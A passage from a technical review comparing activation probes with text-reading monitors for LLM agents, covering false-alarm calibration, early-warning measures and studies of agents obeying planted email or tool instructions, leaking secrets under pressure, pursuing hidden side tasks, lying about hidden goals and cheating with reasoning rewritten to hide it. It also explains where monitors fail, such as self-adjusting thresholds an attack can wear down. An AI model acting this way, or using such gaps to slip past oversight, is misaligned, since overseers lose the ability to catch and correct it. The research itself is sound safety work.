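| The same moment in the same task, with no planted text | 80% | 17% |
| A harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
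| An ordinary instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The matched examples were of the first two kinds, so the probes improved on ordinary instructions without training on any. The threshold was part of the original problem, since nobody had calibrated 0.5 to a false-alarm budget. But calibrating on normal traffic alone would not guarantee a low false-alarm rate on these cases, because they may be too rare there to affect the threshold. The operator should therefore score them separately. These probes detect exposure to an attack, so the results don't show how often they would fire when an agent reads an attack and ignores it.

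Thresholds may also stop working when the kind of task changes. In a test on synthetic data, Sinha found that probes at four layers all ranked cases well, but their calibrated thresholds drifted on new data. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm budget gave rates of 4.5% to 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources and less than 1% on prompts from other sources. The same shift in scores that lowers the false-alarm rate can also make a monitor miss failures or detect them later.

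### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao's audit shows how large the gap between ranking and alarms can be. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used the visible text, a probe on activations and a joint monitor that used both. All thresholds followed the 95% confidence rule. The settings had different targets and units:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The monitor judges whether an input is high-stakes, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. The unit is one input, with 69 harmless ones for calibration.
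- **Refusals.** The monitor predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request before the model writes anything. The unit is one request, with 372 for calibration.
- **Planted instructions.** In AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-7B has just read a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The unit is one case, which the agent attempts ten times, with 100 cases for calibration.
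- **Browser tasks.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software, and the monitor predicts whether it will fail. The unit is one task template, with 23 for calibration.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms | 5% budget: recall | 10% budget: false alarms | 10% budget: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes inputs, text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
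| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions, text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Planted instructions, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| Planted instructions, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
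| Planted instructions, average activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Browser tasks, last-token activation | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding activations improved detection in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs, it raised recall by 26 percentage points at a 5% budget (95% interval 15 to 43). At a 10% budget, the gain was about eight points and could be due to chance. On refusals, the gains were about 11 points at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. Some of the refusal test requests had also appeared in the training data, but when Gao kept only the 762 new ones, activations still added eight points at the 5% budget. For refusals, the text monitor also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter model, which made it a fairly strong baseline.

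On AgentDojo, the monitor with the AUROC of 0.92 averages the activations over the whole request. The agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once in 38 cases, and the monitor caught none of these at its 5% threshold and four at its 10% threshold. It raised no false alarms at either, so lower thresholds might have caught more, but Gao had fixed the thresholds before the test. Part of the gap between the AUROC and the recall may arise because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the recall over cases.

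The other three AgentDojo monitors had AUROCs near 0.80, but thresholds meant to keep their false alarms under 10% produced them on 14 or 15 of 75 cases (18.7% to 20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets had different user tasks, which alone may have shifted the scores. A larger calibration set drawn from the same calibration tasks would not have fixed this.

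The AgentDojo results are scored per case over ten attempts, which limits what they show. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts crosses the threshold, and as a catch if any harmful attempt does. In 31 cases, the agent obeyed in some attempts and not in others, so these cases count towards both the false-alarm rate and recall. This scoring suits a system that retries tasks, but the office agent attempts each task once. When Gao rescored the data using only the first attempt and recalibrated, the text monitor's false-alarm rate at the 10% budget fell from 20.0% to 8.8%, and the joint monitor's fell to 11.8%. The results also depended heavily on which attempt Gao used, with the text monitor's recall at the 10% budget ranging from 5% to 94%.

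The sample is also small. Gao planned for at least 40 cases with a harmful attempt but got 38, and therefore labels the test as having insufficient support. Still, the 0.92 monitor missed all 38, which would happen only about 2% of the time if it caught 10% of such cases on average, so its recall was very probably low. Results also differed between applications. At the 5% budget, every catch and every false alarm came from the tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service, where the text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

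The browser tasks had only 23 calibration templates, and the rule needed at least 29 to set a threshold for even a 10% false-alarm budget. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never fired. Reporting this as a 0% false-alarm rate would be true but misleading.

Gao also tried training the refusal probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing the probe with the higher AUROC would therefore have chosen the one that performed worse at that budget. This test was exploratory, since Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% budget did worse, with recall falling from 71.9% to 57.4%.

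Gao concludes that no monitor in the audit qualifies as a valid alarm. That verdict depends partly on Gao's choice to require 80% recall at both budgets. An operator with a good action gate behind the monitor might accept 64% recall at a false-alarm rate below 1%, which the joint monitor achieved on high-stakes inputs. The AgentDojo monitors are closest to what the office agent needs, but none of them comes near that performance.

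### Risk control for monitors that check repeatedly

Risk control is a family of calibration methods that limit how often a monitor makes a chosen kind of error. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied it to monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. Their monitor fires the first time a score crosses one fixed threshold. They count any alarm during a safe sequence as a false alarm, so the guaranteed limit on false alarms covers all the checks in a sequence together.

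They tested two ways of choosing the threshold. Conformal risk control accepts a threshold if (k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α, where k is the number of the m harmless calibration runs that cross it. This gives the same counts as the rule Huang and colleagues used. The other method calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and accepts the threshold only if the bound is within the budget. Like Gao's rule, this method usually sets a higher threshold and catches fewer failures.

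Schirmer and colleagues compared both with e-valuator, a sequential test by Sadhuka and colleagues (2025). After each check, e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a harmful run than in a harmless one. With a 5% budget, it fires when this ratio reaches 1/0.05 = 20. For example, suppose the first four scores are 4, 0.5, 4 and 3 times as likely in a harmful run as in a harmless one, given the scores before them. The ratio goes from 1 to 4, then 2, 8 and 24, so the alarm sounds at the fourth check.

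If the ratio is exact, the monitor can run this test after every token without exceeding its false-alarm limit. In harmless runs, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however many checks there are. If more than 5% of those runs ever reached 20, stopping each one there would make the average ratio exceed 1, which is impossible. But e-valuator has to estimate the ratio from data, so the guarantee is only approximate. On mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, the version with the threshold of 1/α exceeded its 5% and 10% limits. A second version, which sets the threshold from extra calibration runs, stayed within its limits.

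In the same tests, the simple thresholds flagged faulty solutions after about half of the text, while e-valuator flagged them much later. Schirmer and colleagues count this as an advantage of simple thresholds, but they measured each monitor's delay only on the failures it caught. A monitor that also catches difficult failures near the end can therefore look slower.

The quality of the score mattered more than the calibration method. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps caught over 90% of faulty solutions by Mistral, while those using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half. None of the tests involved agents taking harmful actions.

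An operator can also use risk control to limit missed failures by calibrating on harmful runs instead of harmless ones. This suits cases where a miss is much worse than an interruption, but the false-alarm rate can then be very high. It also requires enough independent harmful runs, which are usually harder to collect.

Some systems adjust the threshold during use to keep the alarm rate steady. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyses a rule that raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after each alarm and lowers it by ηα after each check without one, where η sets the size of the adjustments. In the long run, alarms occur at rate α whether or not something has gone wrong. If an attack permanently raises all scores by 0.2 and η is 0.01, the monitor raises only 0.2/0.01 = 20 extra alarms before the rate returns to normal. So a steady alarm rate under such a rule is no evidence that the monitor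 still works.

### When harmful actions are rare

Even within its budget, a monitor has low precision when harm is rare. Suppose an office agent takes 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate per action. It catches seven harmful actions and raises about 5,000 false alarms on the other 99,990, so only about one alarm in 715 is correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the monitor could raise only seven false alarms, a rate of 0.007%. By the formula above, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 43,000 independent harmless actions, and few published tests are close to that size.

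The false alarm rate also depends on whether you count per action or per task. If each task takes 20 actions, the 100,000 actions make up 5,000 tasks. If alarms are independent, a 5% rate per action would interrupt 64% of these tasks, or about 3,200.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it reduced alarms here in the same proportions as the slower pass in Anthropic's auto mode, about 235 false alarms and six correct ones would remain. Whether a false alarm is tolerable depends on what it triggers, since rereading a paragraph is much less disruptive than stopping the task.

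### Measured false-alarm rates

The false alarm rates below have different units, so a lower number doesn't mean a better monitor. For example, a rate of 0.4% per tool call would cause at least one false alarm in 33% of tasks with 100 calls if the alarms were independent. The thresholds also differ in strictness, and several monitors with low false alarm rates miss many failures.

| Study | What the monitor looks for | Harmless unit | Measured false-alarm rate |
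| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with a cyberattack | Ordinary long prompt | 1.23% for the selected probe |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Actions the user didn't authorise | Ordinary tool call | 0.4% after both passes |
| Sinha | A coming unsafe call | Attacked case in which the agent behaved safely | 100% (99 of 99) with mixed training data |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Planted text in the latest tool result | Same moment without the planted text | Median 80%, or 17% with matched examples |
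| Gao, AgentDojo | Carrying out a planted instruction | Case with up to ten attempts | 18.7% to 20.0% for three monitors with a 10% budget |
| *Detection Is Not Early Warning* | Repetitive loops | Healthy response | 4.5% to 5.6% with a 5% budget |
| Huang and colleagues | Task failure | Successful run | 7.2% to 13.1% with a 10% budget |
| Yu and colleagues | Harmful content | Safe response | 7.41% |
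| Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Content Safety* | Reasoning errors | Correct trace | 1.04% (2 of 193) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Errors in physics solutions | Correct solution | About 35%, averaged over eight monitors |

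## Measuring which monitor fires first

A monitor can have a long lead just because it fires too often. One that raised an alarm at token 1 of every run would warn 2,039 tokens before the office agent writes the outside address, but it would be useless. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* cites a milder case from Duan and colleagues (2026), who built detectors for repetition loops. The detectors fired 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before the repetition started, but also on 24% to 34% of harmless responses. A lead is therefore meaningful only if the operator has already set the threshold to meet a false-alarm budget and someone has marked the onset in each harmful run.

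### Why the median lead can mislead

Suppose two monitors have the same 5% false-alarm budget per task and score the same five harmful runs. The table gives the distance in tokens from each monitor's first alarm to the onset.

| Harmful run | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 600 before | 600 before |
| 2 | 500 before | 500 before |
| 3 | No alarm | 100 before |
| 4 | No alarm | 40 before |
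| 5 | No alarm | 10 after |
| Median lead over caught runs | 550 before | 100 before |

A monitor's median lead covers only the runs it catches, so catching difficult runs late makes the monitor look slower. Monitor A has a much longer median lead than monitor B, even though B does at least as well on every run. A better measure is the share of all harmful runs in which the alarm comes at least a given number of tokens before the harmful behaviour begins. Both monitors warn at least 150 tokens ahead in 40% of harmful runs. The share with any advance warning is 40% for monitor A and 80% for monitor B.

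How far before the action an alarm must fire depends on what has to happen after it. If a second model needs three seconds to check the alarm and the agent generates 50 tokens a second, the alarm must fire at least 150 tokens before the action. A trace monitor's alarm should be timed from when its verdict arrives. If the monitor needs only the text up to token 1,600 but its verdict arrives at token 1,750, a probe that crosses its threshold at token 1,700 fires first.

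Errors in marking the onset also change the measured lead. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a language model marked where each loop began, and people then checked the marks. For one of the three models studied, the labelling model had placed ten of 139 onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. An alarm that fired well after one of these loops began, but before its marked onset, would have counted as a warning.

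### The PREWARN protocol

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* combines these requirements in a protocol called PREWARN, which works for any failure with a marked onset. After calibrating the threshold, the evaluator compares each first alarm with the onset. The main measures are:

- **Detection rate:** the share of failing responses that raise an alarm anywhere.
- **Early-warning rate:** among the failing responses with an alarm, the share in which the first alarm comes before the onset.
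- **Lead:** the median distance from the first alarm to the onset, over the same responses.
- **Warning coverage:** the share of tokens flagged in the 256 tokens just before the onset. Comparing it with the share flagged earlier in the response shows whether the signal grows as the failure approaches.

The protocol also includes a chance reference, which is a monitor that flags tokens at random. It will sometimes fire before the onset, and more often when failures begin late in the response. At a 5% budget, random alarms caught about a third of the loops in the case study, and 17% to 34% of those alarms came before the onset. An early-warning rate of 30% could therefore be no better than chance.

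### Repetition loops as a test case

The case study covers three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, medicine and following instructions. In the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses fell into a loop that lasted until the 4,096-token limit. The onset is the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible.

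The table compares a frozen probe with two simple rules at a 5% budget. The length rule flags only the last token of a response that reaches the limit. The repetition rule measures how many recent tokens repeat earlier ones.

| Model and monitor | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset |
| Apertus, repetition rule | 0.9983 | 27% | 230 after |
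| Apertus, frozen probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 before |
| Llama, length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 after |
| Llama, repetition rule | 0.9981 | 36% | 262 after |
| Llama, frozen probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 before |
| Mistral, length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 after |
| Mistral, repetition rule | 0.9974 | 20% | 301 after |
| Mistral, frozen probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 after |

The length rule can never warn of a loop, but on Llama and Mistral it has the highest AUROC of the three. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it uses each response's highest token score, wherever that token is. In a loop, the highest score usually comes deep inside the repetition. Keeping only that token's score would remove almost every early warning but leave the AUROC unchanged.

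Choosing between probes by AUROC works badly for the same reason. Across 27 training methods, the rank correlation between validation AUROC and warning coverage on the test data was 0.33, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the methods by validation warning coverage instead raised the correlation to 0.94. Across the layers of Apertus, AUROC never fell below 0.96, while warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

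A high AUROC can hide late detection outside language models too. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* cites a hospital study of a model that predicts sepsis (Kamran et al., 2024). The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 over those made before clinicians had ordered the relevant tests or treatment.

On Apertus and Llama, the median first alarm of the frozen and adapted probes came 137 to 232 tokens before the onset, or about three to five seconds at 50 tokens a second. The signal also grew as the loop approached, with the frozen probe on Apertus flagging 19% of the last 256 tokens before the onset, compared with 6% of earlier ones. On Mistral, the figures were 3% and 5%, so the probe's occasional early alarms did not indicate an approaching loop. Adapting the model's weights did not solve this, as the best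 adapted probe on Mistral still had a median first alarm 44 tokens after the onset.

The probes' success on Apertus and Llama may come partly from response length. Loops in these models usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can identify some of them just by detecting that a response is long. Early warning also transferred poorly to prompts from two sources excluded from training. The frozen probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop, but their early-warning rates fell to 20% and 12%.

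A loop isn't misbehaviour, and it is probably easier to warn of. Its onset is the first repeated passage, which reviewers and the language model mostly agreed on, whereas the onset of an unauthorised transfer depends on what the operator counts as the failure. The study also defines a loop as continuing to the token limit, while an agent can write down a harmful plan and then drop it. Nobody designed the loops to escape detection, either. The case study therefore supports the protocol better than it supports any forecast about harmful actions. It also doesn't show whether a probe beats a trace monitor, because the text baselines were fixed formulas and no language model read the responses as they were generated.

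### Predicting a refusal from a partial trace

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) made an early comparison of the two kinds of monitor in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and predicted whether each model would comply or refuse. To get labels throughout the reasoning trace, they cut it after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. An automatic judge then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The label for sentence 20 therefore shows whether the model's answer would have been safe if it had stopped reasoning there.

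The probe is a logistic classifier applied to the activation at the end of the latest sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. The text monitors include GPT-4.1-nano and a smaller language model fine-tuned on the traces, as well as classifiers built to detect harmful text. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model on the StrongReject set of harmful requests, the probe had an F1 of 69.1, compared with 52.1 for GPT-4.1-nano.

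These scores are computed with "safe" as the positive class, so they measure how well a monitor recognises refusals and do not determine a false-alarm rate. About 27% of the StrongReject examples were safe, so an F1 of 69.1 could come from a monitor that wrongly flags 31% of safe responses and misses 12% of unsafe ones, or from one that flags 10% and misses 26%. Every request was also harmful, so neither false-alarm rate would describe ordinary use.

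F1 also depends on each monitor's threshold. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which does not depend on a single threshold. The next table gives both measures on StrongReject, with the best text monitor chosen separately for each.

| Model | F1: probe | F1: best text monitor | Area: probe | Area: best text monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
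| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the higher F1 on every model. By area under the curve, it is clearly ahead on two models, roughly level on two, and behind on one. On the three models where it has no clear lead by area, much of its F1 advantage may come from a better threshold rather than better evidence. The comparison slightly favours the text monitors because it uses the best of several, chosen after seeing the results, but correcting for this would not give the probe a consistent lead by area.

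Chan and colleagues then tested whether the probe could use the activation after a given number of sentences to predict the answer the model would give many sentences later. With 30 to 40 sentences already written, the probe predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 of about 50 to 60. With no more than five sentences written, its F1 on distant predictions fell to between 35 and 40. Probes trained only to predict the immediate answer forecast later answers better than probes trained to do so, which suggests that the answer often doesn't change over the rest of the trace.

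In another test, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. Much of the signal therefore exists as soon as the model has read the request, perhaps because some requests are much more likely to be refused than others. Chan and colleagues made these forecasts only with probes, so their results show that a probe can predict an answer before it exists, but not that it does so earlier than a trace monitor would.

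### When the model settles on an answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked both kinds of monitor through the trace. It tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier questions came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond, which requires graduate-level science knowledge.

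Three methods were used to predict the model's final choice at each point in a trace. An attention probe, trained on random prefixes, read the activations up to that point. Forced answering cut the trace there and made the model choose immediately. The trace monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and named an option if the model seemed to have settled on one, or replied "N/A" otherwise.

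On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder ones, all three started near chance and improved together, at least for DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference in slope near zero means two methods improved at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
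| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, where the probe and monitor still improved at different rates on hard questions. Comparing slopes also doesn't show which method is ahead, since one could stay ahead throughout while both improved equally fast.

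The "N/A" option discourages the monitor from solving the question itself, so the comparison measures when the trace reveals an answer. A monitor told to guess would probably do much better on easy questions, because Gemini can often answer them without reading any reasoning. The gap on MMLU is therefore good evidence that the model already has an answer the trace does not reveal, but weaker evidence that no text monitor could have predicted that answer.

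In 215 of 522 easy traces, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 started with at least 90% confidence in one option and never dropped below that. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction stayed the same. On a question about Python, however, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option before the model identified a difference between Python versions at step 38 and changed its answer. An alarm triggered by the earlier confidence would have been wrong.

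Attention probes that pooled the whole prefix succeeded, while linear probes that read a single token did little better than chance. Early probe accuracy was lower for smaller models in the DeepSeek family, and it started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This fits the idea that a probe gains a long lead when the model can answer without its reasoning.

Predicting a quiz answer is convenient to study, but it differs from detecting misbehaviour. Every trace ends in one of four options, so there are no harmless runs on which to count false alarms. Choosing option B is also not something the model might recognise as forbidden.

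### Prediction before any reasoning

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studies a target closer to misbehaviour. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. Reasoning counts as "motivated" if the model chooses the hinted option but would have answered differently without the hint.

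A non-linear probe on the activations before the first reasoning token separated motivated cases from those in which the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway. It did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the complete trace and final answer. A probe on the activations at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly on Llama. The early probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 on the harder task of identifying motivated cases before the outcome was known, when the other cases included ones where the model would resist the hint.

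This is the clearest case of a probe matching a trace monitor without using any of the trace, but the conditions favoured the probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed the traces that mentioned the hint, and those would have given the monitor its best evidence. The monitor, GPT-5-nano, is a small model that worked from instructions, while the probe was trained on thousands of labelled examples. The models being monitored always chose the most likely next token, so each prompt fixed its outcome in advance, as in Sinha's study.

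They also measured how well a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured at different points in the trace. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start, close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and 95% near the end. This measures exposure to the hint, not whether the model will follow it. But if other signals fade in the same way, a probe that reads only the current token could lose a warning signal it detected at the start.

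### A decision that forms late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found almost the opposite. Their assistant, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak. They trained linear probes to predict this decision at four points in the reasoning. A text classifier that read only the conversation had an AUROC of 0.631.

| Share of the reasoning written | Probe's AUROC |
| --- | --- |
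| 25%, 50% and 75% | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.976 |

A probe in this setting would give almost no warning until the last quarter of the trace. Mendi and Bent themselves caution that by the end, the reasoning may already state the decision, so a probe on those activations may only recover what the model has just written.

The result is based on 196 examples and shortened conversations. With full conversations, there was a modest signal before the reasoning began. The probes also read one token at a time. Probes of this design failed for Boppana and colleagues when pooled probes worked, so a better probe might have detected the decision sooner. There is some evidence that the decision forms earlier. When the researchers kept the first half of the reasoning instead of replacing it with filler, the model's decisions moved back towards those it made with the full reasoning.

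When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The studies may plausibly conflict, then, because reasoning contributes more to the decision in some than in others. If the model can decide from the prompt alone, the trace mostly follows a choice already made, and a probe can fire long before a monitor that reads the trace. If the model works out its choice in the trace, a probe has little to detect beforehand. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the same probe design scores high early for Llama but late for Qwen, which suggests that the model matters as well.

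The office agent could fall into either group. If it treats any instruction in an email as part of its job, a probe might detect this before it starts reasoning. If it weighs the verification request for several hundred tokens, an alarm at token 400 would be little more than a guess about what it will do.

### What activations can add to the text

A model with fixed weights computes its activations h from the text x that it has read and written so far, so h = f(x) for some fixed function f. A probe's score g(h) = g(f(x)) is therefore also a function of the text. Let Y be 1 if the run ends in the harmful call and 0 otherwise. The best possible forecast from the text is P(Y = 1 | x), and adding h cannot improve it, because anyone who has x and knows f can calculate h.

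So in principle, an ideal reader of the full text could warn at least as early as any probe. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* applies the same reasoning to adapted probes, which can make a signal easier to read but cannot add information missing from the response so far.

Running the model forward approximates the ideal reader. From token 400 of the office trace, 20 continuations of about 1,660 tokens each would take some 33,000 tokens, or 16 times the length of the original trace and call. That is far too much computation to repeat at every sentence, but it is useful for testing. If only three of 20 continuations from token 900 forward the folder, the best forecast at that point is about a 15% chance of forwarding. An alarm on similar prefixes would be wrong roughly 85% of the time, whether a probe or a trace monitor raised it, because the outcome depends on tokens that have not yet been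 sampled.

The argument assumes that the reader has all the text, knows the model, and has unlimited ability to work out what follows. Each of these assumptions can be false for a real trace monitor.

A monitor may not receive the whole context. If it gets the trace but not the supplier's email, or sees only a summary of the reasoning, the agent's activations contain information that the monitor lacks.

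Knowing which model wrote the text can matter just as much. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two models to have different hidden goals, then had both deny having one of those goals, so only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a reader who didn't know which model was speaking could not tell which denial was false. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. This is consistent with the argument, because the ideal reader must know f, and f differs between the models. An operator's text monitor can learn some of f by training on past runs of the model it monitors.

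Even when a language model monitor has the right text, it may fail to use it. *Reasoning Theater* suggests this could happen because a large agent may recognise a fact or plan from its own knowledge, while a smaller monitor would have to reconstruct it from the words.

*A False Average* (2026) shows that a monitor's activations can contain evidence of cheating that its verdict does not reflect. The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter model transcripts in which another model had cheated on its task, with the reasoning rewritten to hide this. Monitors' verdicts scored only 0.57 to 0.62, close to chance, while a probe on the 8-billion-parameter model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.94. The probe reached only 0.71 to 0.78 when the model read just the actions, so the rewritten reasoning still held useful evidence. An operator without access to the agent's activations could try the same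 method by training a probe on an open model that reads the agent's trace.

A probe, as a small classifier on one layer, can miss evidence that is plain in the text. On Mistral, for example, the rules that counted repeated tokens flagged more of each loop than the adapted probes did.

Probes are usually trained on labelled runs, while language-model monitors often work from instructions alone, so many comparisons mix the effect of training with the effect of using activations. In Sinha's results, a trained word-count classifier matched the probe, but no untrained written forecast did. A comparison needs to include a trained text classifier to show how much the activations contribute.

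### Tests on agents

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports the closest test on agents. An agent holds a secret, such as an access token, and has instructions never to share it. Another agent asks for it over as many as 20 rounds. The first agent often refuses several times before giving in. At each call to the model, the monitors predict whether that call will reveal the secret.

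Raghav compares a leaking call only with other calls from the same scenario and round, so the tendency of leaks to come early doesn't raise a monitor's score. The text monitors read the conversation with the secret masked. One is Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability and was not trained on these cases. Another is a word-count classifier trained on the same calls as the probe. All scores in this table are AUROCs.

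| Monitor | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe before any output | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the reasoning | Not applicable | 0.91 |
| Jev | 0.75 | 0.60 (development data) |
| GPT-5-nano | — | 0.36 (development data) |
| Trained word-count classifier | 0.96 | — |

In the gpt-oss-20b column, Jev and GPT-5-nano read the same reasoning as the probe. GPT-5-nano's score below 0.5 means it tended to rate leaking calls as less likely to leak than other calls. The probe was clearly better than both untrained monitors, although its 0.91 comes from test episodes and their scores come from development episodes. The probe's rise from 0.82 to 0.91 suggests that the reasoning adds evidence, but that test had only 26 leaking calls, and on the development data the probe had already reached 0.91 before any reasoning.

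Raghav also compared the monitors at similar false-positive rates, but only on Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the 38 leaking calls, while Jev caught 26% at a similar false-positive rate. On the same model, the trained word-count classifier came within 0.02 of the probe's AUROC, so most of the probe's advantage over Jev seems to come from training.

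The harmless calls that set this threshold came from episodes where nobody asked for the secret. The 5% rate therefore doesn't cover calls where the agent comes under pressure and refuses, which are the most likely source of false alarms. The rate is also per call, and Qwen's episodes under pressure averaged about 20 scored calls. Raghav reports that halting on any alarm would stop most benign episodes, and that a second check of the text did not fix this.

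The probe also gave little advance warning. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether an episode would ever contain one. It fired even when the agent shared information it was allowed to share, so what it detects is closer to an imminent disclosure than to a broken rule.

For the reasoning model, Raghav took the highest probe score over all the reasoning tokens in a call. That score is available before the agent's output, but it doesn't show at what point in the reasoning the probe would have fired, or whether a trace monitor would have fired sooner.

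*Telling FIBS* tests agents that carry out a hidden side task alongside the user's task. A language model marked the onset, which was the first step that served the side task. After each tool call, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and measured how a probe's score changed between the answers "Yes" and "No". On one benchmark, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. On another, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%.

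These differences are small, and the test doesn't measure early warning. Every step from the onset of the side task counts as positive, so a monitor gets credit even if it flags the task long after it has begun. In one published example, the probe crossed its threshold at the onset, where an action gate could also have acted. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. For two of the three models, the chat format also removed earlier reasoning before the probe read the transcript. The results can help choose a monitor of actions, but they don't compare a probe with a trace monitor.

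### The missing comparison

No study published by early October 2026 appears to compare a probe and a trace monitor on the same growing trace of a tool-using reasoning model, with the same false-alarm budget for both and the start of the misbehaviour marked. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* describes PreAct-Bench (Xu and colleagues, 2026), which also comes close. The benchmark cuts agent runs before the first openly unethical step and tests how well language models and a linear probe predict what will happen next. But it scores them by F1 on equal numbers of ethical and unethical runs, without a false-alarm budget.

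An operator could make the missing comparison by running both monitors on the same labelled test runs, including those in which the agent reads the planted email and ignores it. Each monitor's threshold should be set so that both raise an alarm on the same share of harmless tasks. Adding a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much of any difference comes from training.

For each harmful run, the operator would record when each monitor's alarm became available and how far that was from both the sentence where the agent adopts the plan and the first harmful token in the call. Runs that a monitor misses should stay in the results as misses. The operator would also sample continuations from the prefix at each monitor's first alarm to estimate how likely the harmful call was at that point, which would distinguish well-founded early alarms from lucky ones.

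Because both monitors score the same runs, even a small test could be informative. Suppose the probe fires first in 70% of the harmful runs that are not ties. With 20 such runs, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and with 40, about 2%.

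## Choosing what to do when an alarm sounds

After an alarm at token 1,500 of the office trace, the agent keeps writing until other software responds. The response can range from adding a line to a log file to replacing the agent's action. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Response | What the alarm has to supply | What a false alarm costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
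| Log the score | A score and the token where it occurred | Almost nothing |
| Call a stronger monitor | A score and the trace so far | One extra reading |
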